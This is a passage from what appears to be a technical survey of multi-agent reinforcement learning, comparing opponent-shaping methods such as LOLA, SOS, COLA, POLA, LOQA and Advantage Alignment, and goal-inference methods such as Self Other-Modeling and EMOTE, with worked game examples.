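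Agent 1 needs more than one observation to find the right replacement. A step of −0.1 fits the true V², but it also fits an agent 2 whose goal is θ² = −1 whatever agent 1 does, with V² = −θ² − ½ × θ² × θ². The mixed derivative for that agent is zero, so agent 1 could not shape it. To tell the two apart, agent 1 can change its own policy and observe agent 2's next step. If agent 1 moves to θ¹ = 2 while θ² is still 0, the agent with the true V² takes a step of −0.2, and the one with a fixed target again takes a step of −0.1.

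## LOLA's successors and what they assume about the other agent

LOLA's update requires agent 2's policy parameters, its rewards and an assumption about how it learns. Later methods need less of this information or use it more safely. SOS keeps LOLA's assumptions but makes learning stable. COLA changes the assumption about how agent 2 learns, POLA replaces parameters with policies, and LOQA and Advantage Alignment don't predict a learning step. All five still use agent 2's rewards.

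### SOS: fading out the shaping term

Two LOLA agents can move away from an outcome that naive learners would keep, and both end up worse off. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. Let x and y be how hard each rider pedals forwards, with negative numbers for pedalling backwards:

V¹ = 2x − (x + y) × (x + y)

V² = 2y − (x + y) × (x + y)

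Each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves smoothly only if one of them pedals backwards. Each rider's naive gradient is 2 − 2(x + y), so naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1, and their returns there sum to 0.

At such a point agent 2's next naive step is zero, so predicting it does not change agent 1's update, but the shaping term is η × (−2) × (−2) = 4η. Agent 1 pedals harder because a naive agent 2 would respond by easing off. Agent 2 does the same for the same reason. With step sizes of 0.1 they settle at x + y = 4/3, where their average return is −4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

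Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1:

new θ¹ = θ¹ + δ · (naive gradient + prediction term + p · shaping term)

With p = 1 this is LOLA with the prediction term kept, and with p = 0 it is LookAhead. The algorithm chooses a new p at each update using two rules. The first lowers p if full shaping would turn the agents' combined update against LookAhead's direction. The second applies when the naive gradients are small, and sets p to their squared length, so shaping fades out as the agents approach a point where naive learners would stop.

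Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. A fixed point is one where every naive gradient is zero. LOLA has no such guarantee. Over 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS agents averaged a return of 0 and LOLA agents averaged −4/9. The two methods gave almost identical results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

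*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) paired LOLA with SOS in the tandem game and found that the LOLA agent exploits the SOS agent. Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but each developer does better by submitting LOLA whatever the other submits, so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. Hutter also points out that the original SOS experiments used the same p for all agents, which implicitly requires them to coordinate. In Hutter's version, each agent calculates p separately.

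SOS keeps all of LOLA's assumptions about agent 2, treating it as a naive learner with known parameters and a known value function, but relies less on the shaping term where it would do harm.

### COLA: two agents that model each other correctly

LOLA agents wrongly treat each other as naive, and second-order agents make the same kind of mistake one level up. *COLA* instead looks for a pair of update rules, f¹ and f², that are correct about each other:

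f¹(θ¹, θ²) = α · ∂/∂θ¹ V¹(θ¹, θ² + f²(θ¹, θ²))

f²(θ¹, θ²) = α · ∂/∂θ² V²(θ¹ + f¹(θ¹, θ²), θ²)

Here α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. Each rule maximises the agent's return after the other agent's step, and the predicted step is the one the other agent actually takes. Repeatedly raising the order of LOLA sometimes leads to such a pair of rules, but it can also diverge. In the tandem game with α = 1, for example, the predicted steps roughly double with each order. COLA therefore trains two neural networks to output f¹ and f², adjusting them until the two sides of each equation nearly match across many sampled pairs of policies.

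*COLA* shows that even mutually correct update rules can push agents away from stable fixed points, which disproves Letcher's earlier suggestion that the agents' mistaken view of each other caused the arrogant behaviour. In the tandem game with α = 0.1, if f¹ and f² are equal and depend linearly on x + y, the solution that higher-order LOLA approaches brings the riders to rest at x + y ≈ 1.17, with an average return of −0.2. Modelling each other correctly removes about half of LOLA's loss of 0.44, and the rest comes from shaping itself.

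COLA's clearest benefit is stability at high look-ahead rates. In the simplified matching pennies game from earlier, LOLA and SOS diverge for any look-ahead rate α above 1, whereas every linear solution to the COLA equations converges at any α. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 1 played a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff. At a rate of 0.03 they defected, as did the other methods tested.

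COLA needs agent 2's payoff function, parameters and gradients, so it requires as much information as LOLA. It also replaces LOLA's assumption that agent 2 is naive with the more specific assumption that agent 2 shapes by the matching rule. This assumption holds when two COLA agents play each other, but not when the opponent is naive.

### POLA: from parameters to policies

LOLA with opponent modelling did worse than LOLA with full access to the opponent's parameters, partly because networks with different parameters can behave identically and yet learn differently. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two networks of the same design different weights that produced the same policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After one LOLA update, their policies were very different. In another test, LOLA agents with one adjustable number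 per state learned tit-for-tat in all 20 runs, but they never learned it after a change of coordinates that left every policy available.

Proximal LOLA (POLA) measures the size of an update by how much it changes an agent's behaviour. Let D(π, π′) be a measure of how far apart two policies' action probabilities are. Agent 1's new parameters are the θ¹′ that maximises

V¹(θ¹′, θ²′) − β · D(π¹, π¹′)

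where θ²′ is agent 2's expected response to θ¹′, the θ²″ that maximises

V²(θ¹′, θ²″) − β′ · D(π², π²″)

The constants β and β′ set the strength of the penalties on large policy changes. Both expressions depend on the parameters only through the resulting policies, so agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it, provided each maximum is unique. LOLA is the special case in which both agents use linear approximations and measure distance between parameters rather than between policies.

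Solving these problems exactly is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solution with repeated gradient steps. They tested recurrent networks that use the whole history of play in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA agents often learned to defect, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defects. In the Coin Game, played on a three-by-three grid, POLA agents took a larger share of coins of their own colour than LOLA agents did.

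POLA also works when agent 1 has to infer agent 2's policy. Zhao and colleagues fitted a network to agent 2's observed actions, much as Foerster and colleagues had done, and used it in simulated episodes. This made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the Coin Game the agents cooperated slightly less. Agent 1 can use any network that reproduces agent 2's behaviour, so it no longer has to guess how that behaviour is encoded.

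The observer still recovers only a policy. The simulated episodes use the true rules of the game, including agent 2's rewards, since V² appears in the second maximisation. POLA also keeps the assumption that agent 2 does not shape in return.

### LOQA: from learning steps to action values

POLA needs many simulated episodes for each update, because it simulates agent 2's learning. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid this with an assumption about how agent 2 chooses its actions. Let Q²(s, b) be the discounted return that agent 2 can expect if it takes action b in state s. They assume that agent 2's policy is approximately

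π²(b | s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′)

where the sum covers every available action b′. Agent 2 thus favours actions with higher values, and favours them more strongly as the differences grow.

Agent 1 influences these values through its own later actions. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, cooperating was worth −1 + 1.92d more to agent 2 than defecting, where d measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. If d is 0, the difference is −1, and the formula predicts that agent 2 cooperates 27% of the time. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat (d = 1), the difference is 0.92, and the predicted rate rises to 72%. Agent 1 can therefore calculate the benefit of reciprocating without simulating any learning steps.

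The gradient that agent 1 follows is the average over episodes of

Σₜ A¹ₜ · ∂/∂θ¹ [log π¹(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂²(bₜ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two agents' actions, and π̂² is agent 1's estimate of agent 2's policy. A¹ₜ is agent 1's advantage, the amount by which its expected return after those actions exceeds its average return in that state. The first logarithm gives the ordinary policy-gradient update. The second does the shaping by changing agent 1's policy to make agent 2 more likely to repeat actions that were good for agent 1.

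In the three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, they averaged −0.05, so they were not easy to exploit. POLA did about as well against the defector (−0.03) but took 8 hours to train, compared with 2 hours for LOQA on the same kind of processor.

The methods differed more on larger grids, because retaliating for a stolen coin takes more moves there. Aghajohari and colleagues set a threshold that an agent could pass only by cooperating with its own kind and resisting a defector. All three LOQA runs passed on grids up to six by six, and two of three passed on seven by seven. No POLA run passed on a grid larger than three by three, nor did any run of M-FOS, which learns to influence other agents by trial and error.

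The shaping part of the update contains agent 2's rewards. For the action agent 2 took, agent 1 estimates agent 2's action-value function, Q², by summing agent 2's discounted rewards over the rest of the episode. For the other actions, Aghajohari and colleagues assume access to the real Q². They note that agent 1 could use its own estimate of Q² instead, but learning one in the usual way would also require agent 2's rewards.

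The scale of those rewards also matters more than it did in LOLA, where an agent could compensate for a wrong scale by adjusting the step size. If agent 1 overestimates agent 2's rewards tenfold, the formula predicts that tit-for-tat will make agent 2 cooperate almost every time instead of 72% of the time.

In principle, LOQA's assumption could help an observer infer goals. If the formula holds exactly, the difference between two actions' values is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An observer who sees agent 2 cooperate 73% of the time in some state could conclude that cooperating there is worth about 1 more to agent 2 than defecting. LOQA uses the formula only to predict actions from known rewards. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape opponents that don't choose actions according to the formula.

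### Advantage Alignment: multiplying the agents' advantages

Several of LOQA's authors went on to develop Advantage Alignment, which reduces shaping to a correction to agent 1's advantage. As Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, restate it, agent 1 performs an ordinary policy-gradient update but replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ

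The sum runs over the earlier steps k of the episode, and β sets the strength of shaping. With more than two agents, the correction adds up the advantages of all the other agents.

The sum is positive if the episode has gone better than expected for agent 1 and negative if it has gone worse, so multiplying it by agent 2's advantage leads agent 1 to reciprocate. Suppose that βγ = 0.5 and that agent 1 is considering an action with an advantage of −0.2 for itself and −1.0 for agent 2. If agent 2 has just defected and the sum is −2, the corrected advantage is −0.2 + 0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = 0.8, so agent 1 learns to retaliate. If agent 2 has been cooperating and the sum is +2, the corrected advantage is −0.2 + 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −1.2, so agent 1 learns not to harm it.

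This formula has no learning rate, second derivative or simulated update for agent 2, so Duque and colleagues can use it in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with continuous actions and many agents. But A²ₜ, which is agent 2's expected return after the current actions minus its average, depends on agent 2's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it includes the 2 points that agent 2 loses when agent 1 defects, and an observer could not infer this loss from the learning steps of a naive agent 2 in the one-shot game.

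The five methods compare with LOLA as follows.

| Method | What agent 1 assumes about agent 2's behaviour | What it no longer needs | How it gets agent 2's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | Takes one naive gradient step | Nothing | From a known value function |
| COLA | Shapes by the matching update rule | A naive opponent | From a known payoff function |
| POLA | Improves its policy without shaping, and avoids large changes | The opponent's parameters | From simulated episodes with known rules |
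| LOQA | Prefers actions with higher values | A predicted learning step | From recorded rewards and the opponent's real action values |
| Advantage Alignment | Responds to its action values | A predicted learning step | Through its advantage, which depends on its rewards |

### Chicken: knowing the payoffs is not enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and shaping helps them reach it. In the game of chicken, they disagree about which equilibrium they want. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Hutter's version, both get 30 if both swerve and −30 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 40 and the other gets 0. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other, so the game has two equilibria in which one swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers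 to be the one going straight.

Hutter's agents are transparent, meaning each can predict how the other will play against it and base its action on that prediction. To prevent an endless loop of predictions, each must ignore the other with a probability of at least 0.001. The agents update their policies after each one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was almost guaranteed when LOLA agents used a look-ahead rate about three times their actual learning rate, even though the game was not repeated.

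In chicken, two naive learners settle into one of the two equilibria, so they average 20 each. A LOLA agent can do better by steering its opponent. With both learning rates fixed at 1, an agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against an agent with a rate of 1, while its opponent averaged 9.8. Looking further ahead did not help, since an agent with a rate of 10 got 1.0 against the agent with a rate of 3. But if both developers choose 3, their agents average about 21 each, compared with the 30 they would get if both swerved.

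The worst outcome appeared when Hutter used the straight-line approximations from the original LOLA and SOS papers with high look-ahead rates. Both agents went straight, each apparently expecting the other to give way. A simpler version of the game, without mutual prediction, shows how this can happen. Let q¹ and q² be the probabilities that each agent swerves. Then

V¹ = −30 + 30q¹ + 70q² − 40q¹q²

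and V² is the same with the agents swapped. Suppose both are going straight, so that q¹ and q² are 0. Agent 1's gradient has these parts:

- The naive gradient is 30, because swerving would avoid the crash.
- The prediction term is η × 30 × (−40) = −1,200η, because agent 2 is about to swerve more.
- The shaping term is η × 70 × (−40) = −2,800η, because going straight encourages agent 2 to swerve.

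The total is 30 − 4,000η, which is negative if η is above 0.0075. Each agent then keeps going straight because it expects the other to swerve. SOS does not reliably prevent this, because it only keeps the update from opposing LookAhead's, and LookAhead's update also points towards going straight when η is high enough.

Both agents in this example know each other's payoffs exactly but mispredict how the other will learn, so a perfect method of inferring goals would not correct their mistake. Better predictions of the other's learning can help. In *COLA*'s test of the game of chicken at high look-ahead rates, COLA agents swerved, as did LOLA agents that used the exact calculation instead of the straight-line approximation.

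### Shaping an agent with a different role

In all the games so far, an agent could work out the other's payoffs from its own. In the ultimatum game it cannot. Hutter and *COLA* use a version in which a proposer offers to split $10 either equally or $8 to $2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts an equal split but can reject an unequal one, leaving both with nothing. If f is the probability of a fair offer and c the probability of accepting an unfair one, their values are

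V(proposer) = 5f + 8(1 − f)c

V(responder) = 5f + 2(1 − f)c

A naive responder always learns to accept unfair offers more often, because $2 is better than nothing, so the proposer has no reason to be fair. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate sometimes learns to accept them less often, because refusing unfair offers makes fair ones more attractive to the proposer. An SOS responder never does this, Hutter explains, because its update cannot oppose LookAhead's, which always favours accepting. This constraint prevents arrogance, but it also stops the weaker party from bargaining. In *COLA*'s experiments, only COLA consistently reached fair splits at a high look-ahead rate, and every method reached the unfair split at low rates.

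Shaping can therefore work when the agents' payoffs differ, if the shaping agent knows the other's payoffs. A responder that assumed the proposer shared its own payoffs would miscalculate the proposer's gain from being fair as 5 − 2c, which is always positive, and conclude that the proposer already prefers fair offers. The actual gain is 5 − 8c, which is negative if the responder accepts more than five in eight unfair offers.

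Duque and colleagues tested shaping between different roles on a larger scale by applying Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of an economy under climate risk over 100 years. By default, it has five companies, which decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors, which decide which companies to fund. A company's reward is its profit, while the investors seek returns on their holdings. Each company pays for its own mitigation, but that spending protects all of the companies from losses.

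With the simulation's default settings, even very strong environmental incentives hardly changed the agents' behavior. Duque and colleagues therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective, which they found was enough to create a social dilemma. They trained one set of policy parameters for all companies and another for all investors. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment accumulated more total wealth than any PPO agents, including those with a built-in reward for supporting environmentally responsible companies. They also reached the lowest climate risk the simulation allows while spending the least on mitigation.

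PPO agents trained to maximise everyone's total reward found the best policies with up to two companies and two investors, but not in larger groups. Duque and colleagues suggest that in larger groups it is hard to determine how much each agent contributed to the total. Advantage Alignment kept finding good policies as the number of agents grew.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from shaping. In an ordinary social dilemma, selfish agents contribute too little, but here the PPO agents without environmental incentives spent too much on mitigation. Advantage Alignment agents spent less, chose their moments better and shared the cost, so at least part of their gain came from better coordination. The comparison also changed more than the learning rule, because the Advantage Alignment agents shared parameters within each role and the PPO agents did not. (Sharing made PPO perform worse,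 so Duque and colleagues compared each method at its best.)

Duque and colleagues identify another possible cause. If agents estimated their expected returns perfectly, the sum of past advantages in the formula would average zero. But early in training, the estimates lag behind the agents' improving policies, so the sum tends to be positive. The correction then adds a positive multiple of the other agents' advantages to each agent's own, so the agents act partly as if they cared about one another, whether or not anyone reciprocates. This bias fades as the estimates improve, but by then it may have steered the agents away from selfish behaviour.

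The investment study shows that Advantage Alignment can be useful when agents have different actions and rewards, but not that companies can shape investors whose goals they don't know. Training was centralised, and the formula used the advantages of all the agents, calculated from their actual rewards, so companies did not have to assume that investors were like themselves.

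## Self Other-Modeling and the assumption that others are like oneself

LOLA and its successors need agent 2's rewards as an input. Self Other-Modeling (SOM) instead infers agent 2's goal from its actions, choosing from a short list of possible goals rather than recovering a full reward function. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presents the method for games in which each agent draws a hidden goal at the start of an episode, such as a colour of coin to collect. Both agents see the whole grid but cannot communicate, and their rewards depend on both goals. Agent 1 watches agent 2 move, infers which goal would have made agent 1 itself move that way, and uses that goal to choose its own actions in the same episode. SOM does not try to predict or influence how agent 2 learns.

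### One network for both agents

Agent 1 has a single neural network f with parameters θ¹. Its inputs are the state, the goal of the agent about to move and an estimate of the other agent's goal. Its outputs are action probabilities and an estimate of the expected return. To choose its own action, agent 1 computes

π¹ = f(s¹, z¹, ẑ²; θ¹)

where s¹ is the state with agent 1 marked as the one to move, z¹ is agent 1's goal and ẑ² is its current estimate of agent 2's goal. To interpret agent 2's actions, it runs the same network with the places exchanged:

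π̂² = f(s², ẑ², z¹; θ¹)

Now s² marks agent 2 as the one to move, and the estimate ẑ² sits where the moving agent's own goal belongs. If agent 2 has just taken action b, agent 1 adjusts the estimate by gradient steps that make b more likely:

new ẑ² = ẑ² + λ · ∂ log π̂²(b)/∂ẑ²

The step size λ was 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose agent 2 moves left, and agent 1's network gives that move a probability of 0.7 when the goal is orange coins and 0.2 when it is cyan or red ones. The gradient then shifts ẑ² towards orange. The parameters θ¹ change only at the end of the episode, when agent 1 trains on its own reward.

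Because the goals are discrete, there is no gradient for jumping from "orange" to "red". When it acts, the network receives each goal as a list of zeros with a single one, such as (1, 0, 0) for orange, so a blend like (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would be unfamiliar. Raileanu and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. Agent 1 keeps a score ℓᵢ for each goal, adds random noise gᵢ (drawn from a Gumbel distribution) and gives the network the numbers

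yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

If the temperature τ is low, one goal gets nearly all the weight, and higher-scoring goals are more likely to get it. The formula is still smooth, so the gradient can pass through it to the scores. When agent 1 next acts, it gives the network only the highest-scoring goal, so it acts on its best guess as if it were certain, even if another goal scored almost as high.

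In most of the experiments, agent 1 took ten of these gradient steps for every action it saw. Agent 1 resets the network's memory of the episode before each repeat so that the memory doesn't record one move ten times. Increasing the number of steps from one to five improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, but increasing it from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%. The repeated steps make SOM slower to train than the methods Raileanu and colleagues compared it with.

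### The three-colour coin game

The first test is fully cooperative. An eight-by-eight grid contains four coins in each of three colours, and each agent draws one colour as its goal. The agents make ten moves each and collect a coin by stepping on it. At the end, both receive

R = a × a + b × b − c × c

where a and b count the coins of agent 1's and agent 2's colours that the pair collected, and c counts those of the remaining colour. Suppose each agent collects four coins. If each takes two of its own colour and two of its partner's, then a = b = 4, c = 0 and R = 32. If each takes two of its own colour but cannot tell the other two colours apart and takes one of each, then a = b = 3, c = 2 and R = 14.

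Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three baselines: an agent with no model of its partner, an agent with an extra output that predicts the partner's next action, and an agent with a separate network for that prediction, whose internal state feeds into the policy. They also trained an agent that receives its partner's true goal, as an upper bound on what SOM could achieve.

The agent with the true goal learned to collect as many coins of its partner's colour as of its own. SOM agents collected fewer coins of their partner's colour than of their own, but significantly more than of the useless colour. The baselines collected the partner's colour and the useless colour equally often, and all of them earned less than SOM.

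Two of these baselines predicted the partner's actions with about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing randomly among five actions, but still made no use of the partner's goal. An observer can probably predict many moves without knowing the colour, since an agent crossing the grid tends to keep going. Even if a prediction network's internal state contains some information about the colour, the policy has to learn to extract it, whereas SOM's estimate comes in the same form as agent 1's own goal.

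SOM also starts with information that the baselines lack, namely that agent 2 has one of three goals and that agent 1 could have had any of them. Raileanu and colleagues did not test a baseline that uses this list of goals in another way, such as a network trained to predict agent 2's colour. The experiment is good evidence that an explicit estimate of the goal helps, but weaker evidence that simulating oneself is the best way to get one.

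### The recipe and door games

In the competitive recipe game, each agent has to craft one of four recipes: two suns and a star, two stars and a moon, two moons and a lightning bolt, or two lightning bolts and a sun. The four-by-six grid has only two of each item, and the agents' recipes always overlap, so at most one agent can succeed. An agent gets 1 point for crafting its recipe and loses 0.1 for every useless item it picks up. An agent that needs two suns and a star should secure a star early if its rival is collecting stars, but go for the suns if its rival needs one.

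SOM won about 75–80% of its games against each of the three baselines, which won about 15–20%. The agent that was given its rival's true recipe beat SOM by a large margin, so SOM's inference could still improve a lot.

All of the agents had first trained on an easier version without overlapping recipes, where they succeeded about 90% of the time. SOM started the competitive version from a network trained as the baseline with no opponent model, so at least when it played that baseline, its opponent's training closely resembled its own.

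The door game is cooperative, but the agents need to do different things. Five targets lie behind five doors on one side of a five-by-nine grid, with five switches on the other side. A door stays open only while an agent stands on its switch. Each agent has one target, and both get 3 points as soon as either reaches its own, minus 0.1 for every step taken. One agent must therefore ignore its own target, infer its partner's and stand on the matching switch while the partner walks to its target.

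Raileanu and colleagues drew the two players in each episode from a pool of five agents and hid their identities. This kept agents from specialising in switches or targets and recognising each other's speciality, so they learned both roles. SOM again did better than the baselines on average, but its lead over the two that predict actions was smaller than in the other games. Its agents had to learn both roles before they could use their own policy to interpret a partner, and they took longer within each episode to identify the goal.

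### Accuracy and timing

Across the three games, trained SOM agents inferred the other agent's goal correctly in about 60–80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the game, which excludes lucky guesses along the way.

These figures are hard to compare across games because the odds of guessing correctly differ. In the door game, a random guess among five targets would be right 20% of the time. In the recipe game, only two of the other three recipes share an item with an agent's own. If the two agents' recipes always differ, an agent that had learned this could guess correctly half the time. SOM's accuracy is therefore most impressive in the door game, where it helped least.

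An agent also has to infer the goal early enough to act on it. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct inferences came within the first five steps. Accuracy in the coin game was about 75%, so agents had the right colour within five steps in roughly 60% of episodes. In the door game, the correct estimate tended to come later, leaving less time to reach the right switch.

### What the agents must have in common

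SOM's inference assumes that the agents are alike in several ways, and each of these assumptions can fail separately. LOLA's update doesn't require symmetry, although its test games were symmetric.

SOM requires the agents to share a list of goals. One agent cannot infer another's goal if that goal is missing from the list. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) objects that many environments provide no such list. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) expects SOM to work best when each agent draws its goal from a shared set at the start of an episode.

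The two agents must be equally competent, because agent 1 interprets agent 2's moves based on what agent 1 would do with its own abilities. They must also pursue a given goal in the same way. If two routes to a coin are equally short and agent 1 has always taken the left one, its network assigns a low probability to the right-hand route, even though agent 2 is just as capable.

When the roles differ, agent 1 must have played both in training. An agent that had only stood on switches would have no policy for walking to a target, so it would have no basis for recognising another agent's target.

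The second formula also assumes that agent 2's estimate of agent 1's goal is correct, because agent 1 enters its true goal z¹ as that estimate. But agent 2 doesn't know z¹ and may have guessed wrong. In the door game, for example, agent 2 might walk to the wrong switch because it has misjudged agent 1's target. Agent 1 can adjust only its estimate of agent 2's goal, so it may revise that estimate to explain what was really agent 2's mistake about agent 1's goal.

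Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, address this problem for an outside observer. Their method infers both what each agent wants and what it believes the others want. In a simulated driving scenario, it found mismatched beliefs that were missed by methods that assume agents know each other's objectives. The extra unknowns make the problem harder. Khan and colleagues prove that it is non-convex even in simple games, so a gradient method may stop at a local optimum.

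### A wrong goal for a less capable agent

A difference in ability can mislead SOM even when the list of goals is correct. Suppose that agent 1's colour in the coin game is cyan and that it has narrowed agent 2's colour to red or orange. Agent 2 stands in a wide corridor. A red coin lies just to its left, behind a heavy door. An orange coin lies a few steps to its right, and beyond it the corridor curves round to the red coin. Agent 1 can open heavy doors, but agent 2 cannot. Agent 2 wants the red coin, so it goes right and walks past the orange coin to reach it.

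The table shows how likely these moves would be under different assumptions about agent 2.

| Assumption about agent 2 | Each of three steps to the right | Walking past the orange coin | All four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants orange | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Wants red and can open the door | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Wants red but cannot open the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.656 |

SOM uses only the first two rows, because agent 1's own policy always opens the door. After three steps, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 in favour of orange. Walking past the orange coin doesn't change these odds, because the move is as unlikely under red as under orange. An agent 1 that wanted red would turn back towards the door at that point. SOM uses gradient steps instead of multiplying probabilities like this, but those steps also favour whichever goal makes the observed moves more likely.

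The error would halve the pair's reward. Collecting four cyan and four red coins would give them 32, but if agent 1 collects two orange coins in place of two red ones, the reward drops to 16 + 4 − 4 = 16.

An observer that gave all three rows equal weight at the start would be undecided between the first and third after three steps. The fourth move would then favour red by 18 to 1. Agent 1 could also notice that neither of its two explanations predicted the fourth move well, but SOM only compares the goals with one another and doesn't test whether any of them fits.

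### Why a fixed goal is the easier target

Even when the agents are equally capable, SOM solves a much easier problem than inferring the reward function of an agent that is still learning. In the coin game, the other agent has only three possible goals. SOM's predefined list includes "collect red coins" but none of the countless other reward functions that would lead to the same moves, so it avoids nearly all of the ambiguity that inverse reinforcement learning faces.

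Agent 2's goal and policy also stay the same for the whole episode, so every action is evidence about the same thing. By the end of training, agent 1 has practised with every goal on the list and has learned how a competent agent pursues each one. If agent 2 were still early in training and its goal were red coins, its movements might fit all three colours equally well. To learn anything from them, an observer would need to know how far agent 2's training had progressed, or how its policy changes from one update to the next.

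SOM agents learn alongside one another, but they play the same games and train by the same method, so agent 1's policy probably remains a reasonable guide to agent 2's as both improve. That guide is not much use early in training. In the coin game, inference took about 2 million training epochs to reach its final accuracy of about 75%, and the agents started to favour their partner's colour over the useless one only after that. Raileanu and colleagues leave unfamiliar partners and changing strategies to future work.

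### Keeping one's own values but changing the picture

Later methods drop different parts of the assumption that others are like oneself. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) allow the other agent to want different things from the learner, as long as it wants them in a similar way. They point out that SOM is limited to goals the learner can experience for itself.

In EMOTE, the learner keeps its own action-value function, Q, but first alters the state that the other agent sees. If the learner wants green pellets and the other agent wants red ones, exchanging the colours makes the learner's Q favour the moves that the other agent actually makes. A neural network learns which changes to make by minimising

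(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other agent's action) + δ × (size of the changes to the state)

The second term keeps walls and floors unchanged, so that a person can see from the altered state what the learner treats as equivalent.

Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in four grid games against an agent with a fixed policy. The learner took the other agent's inferred rewards into account when choosing its own actions. In two of the games, a button determined which agent could harm the other, and EMOTE's network learned to roughly reverse the button's setting. In one, it changed a setting of 0 to 0.76 on average and a setting of 1 to 0.24. In both games, EMOTE agents harmed the other agent less often than selfish agents did, and less often than agents using an earlier method based on inverse reinforcement learning. Agents with a hand-written rule for altering the state did even less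 harm.

Because all the values pass through the learner's own Q, the inferred rewards have about the same scale as the learner's. This makes the two easy to add together, but the shared scale is an assumption. An EMOTE learner could not discover that the other agent cares ten times as much about its pellets as the learner does about its own.

### One's own network as a starting point

Another option is to begin with one's own policy and let the evidence change it. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, copy a trained agent's networks into an observer and adjust them to predict how the environment will change. The observer isn't told which actions the other agent takes, so it assigns a probability to each possible action, predicts each result and compares the weighted average with what happens next. A penalty grows as the weights move away from those of the original agent,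 so the observer departs from the original only when this improves its predictions.

In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, the observer had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, while the agent it observed had learned to reach the lower-left edge. A decoy moved at random on the same grid. Over five runs, the observer learned to imitate the edge-seeking agent and came close to its score after 35 episodes. Kuhn and colleagues compared the observer only with a random walk and the agent it was imitating, so the experiment doesn't show how much the copied networks helped. They say they have not tested how performance declines as the two agents become less alike. The observer recovers a policy and action values, but the method doesn't separate the other agent's goal from its habits.

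### Allowing for different abilities

The example with the heavy door needs an observer that allows for limited ability. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) allows for limited planning by modelling the other agent as one that plans only a little way ahead before acting. The observer can then make sense of an agent that backtracks or picks up a key it doesn't need. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the idea to mistaken goals and actions, and finds that a model which ignores one kind of mistake makes poor inferences when the agent makes that kind. These models cover mistakes in thinking, whereas agent 2's detour was the best route it could take.

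In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) criticise the practice of predicting a partner from one's own policy because it assumes that both have the same capabilities and conventions. Their agent represents its partner as a list of yes-or-no physical capabilities, such as whether it can pick things up in the kitchen. After each task, the agent samples 500 possible lists, plans how the pair would have done the task under each, and keeps those whose plans resemble what happened. It then credits the partner with the capabilities that appear in most of the lists it kept.

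In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. For a partner with few capabilities, the share of the agent's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 5%. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agent learned to avoid giving its partner jobs it couldn't do, but for two of three types of partner the corrections hardly decreased. There are many equally good ways to prepare a dish, and knowing what a partner can do doesn't determine which one it will choose. The method relaxes the assumption that a partner has the same competence as the agent, but not the assumption that it follows the same conventions.

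People were harder to model than simulated partners. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants, each playing under artificial restrictions. The original method had errors of 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 for the three sets of restrictions. A version that considers many plans for each list of capabilities reduced these to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27, which is a large improvement, but the errors are still discouragingly high. Participants with the first set of restrictions could not handle any of the three vegetables, so they lacked three of the ten capabilities. If the error is the share of capabilities the method got wrong, assuming that these participants could do everything would have given an error of 0.3, almost the same as the improved method's 0.29.

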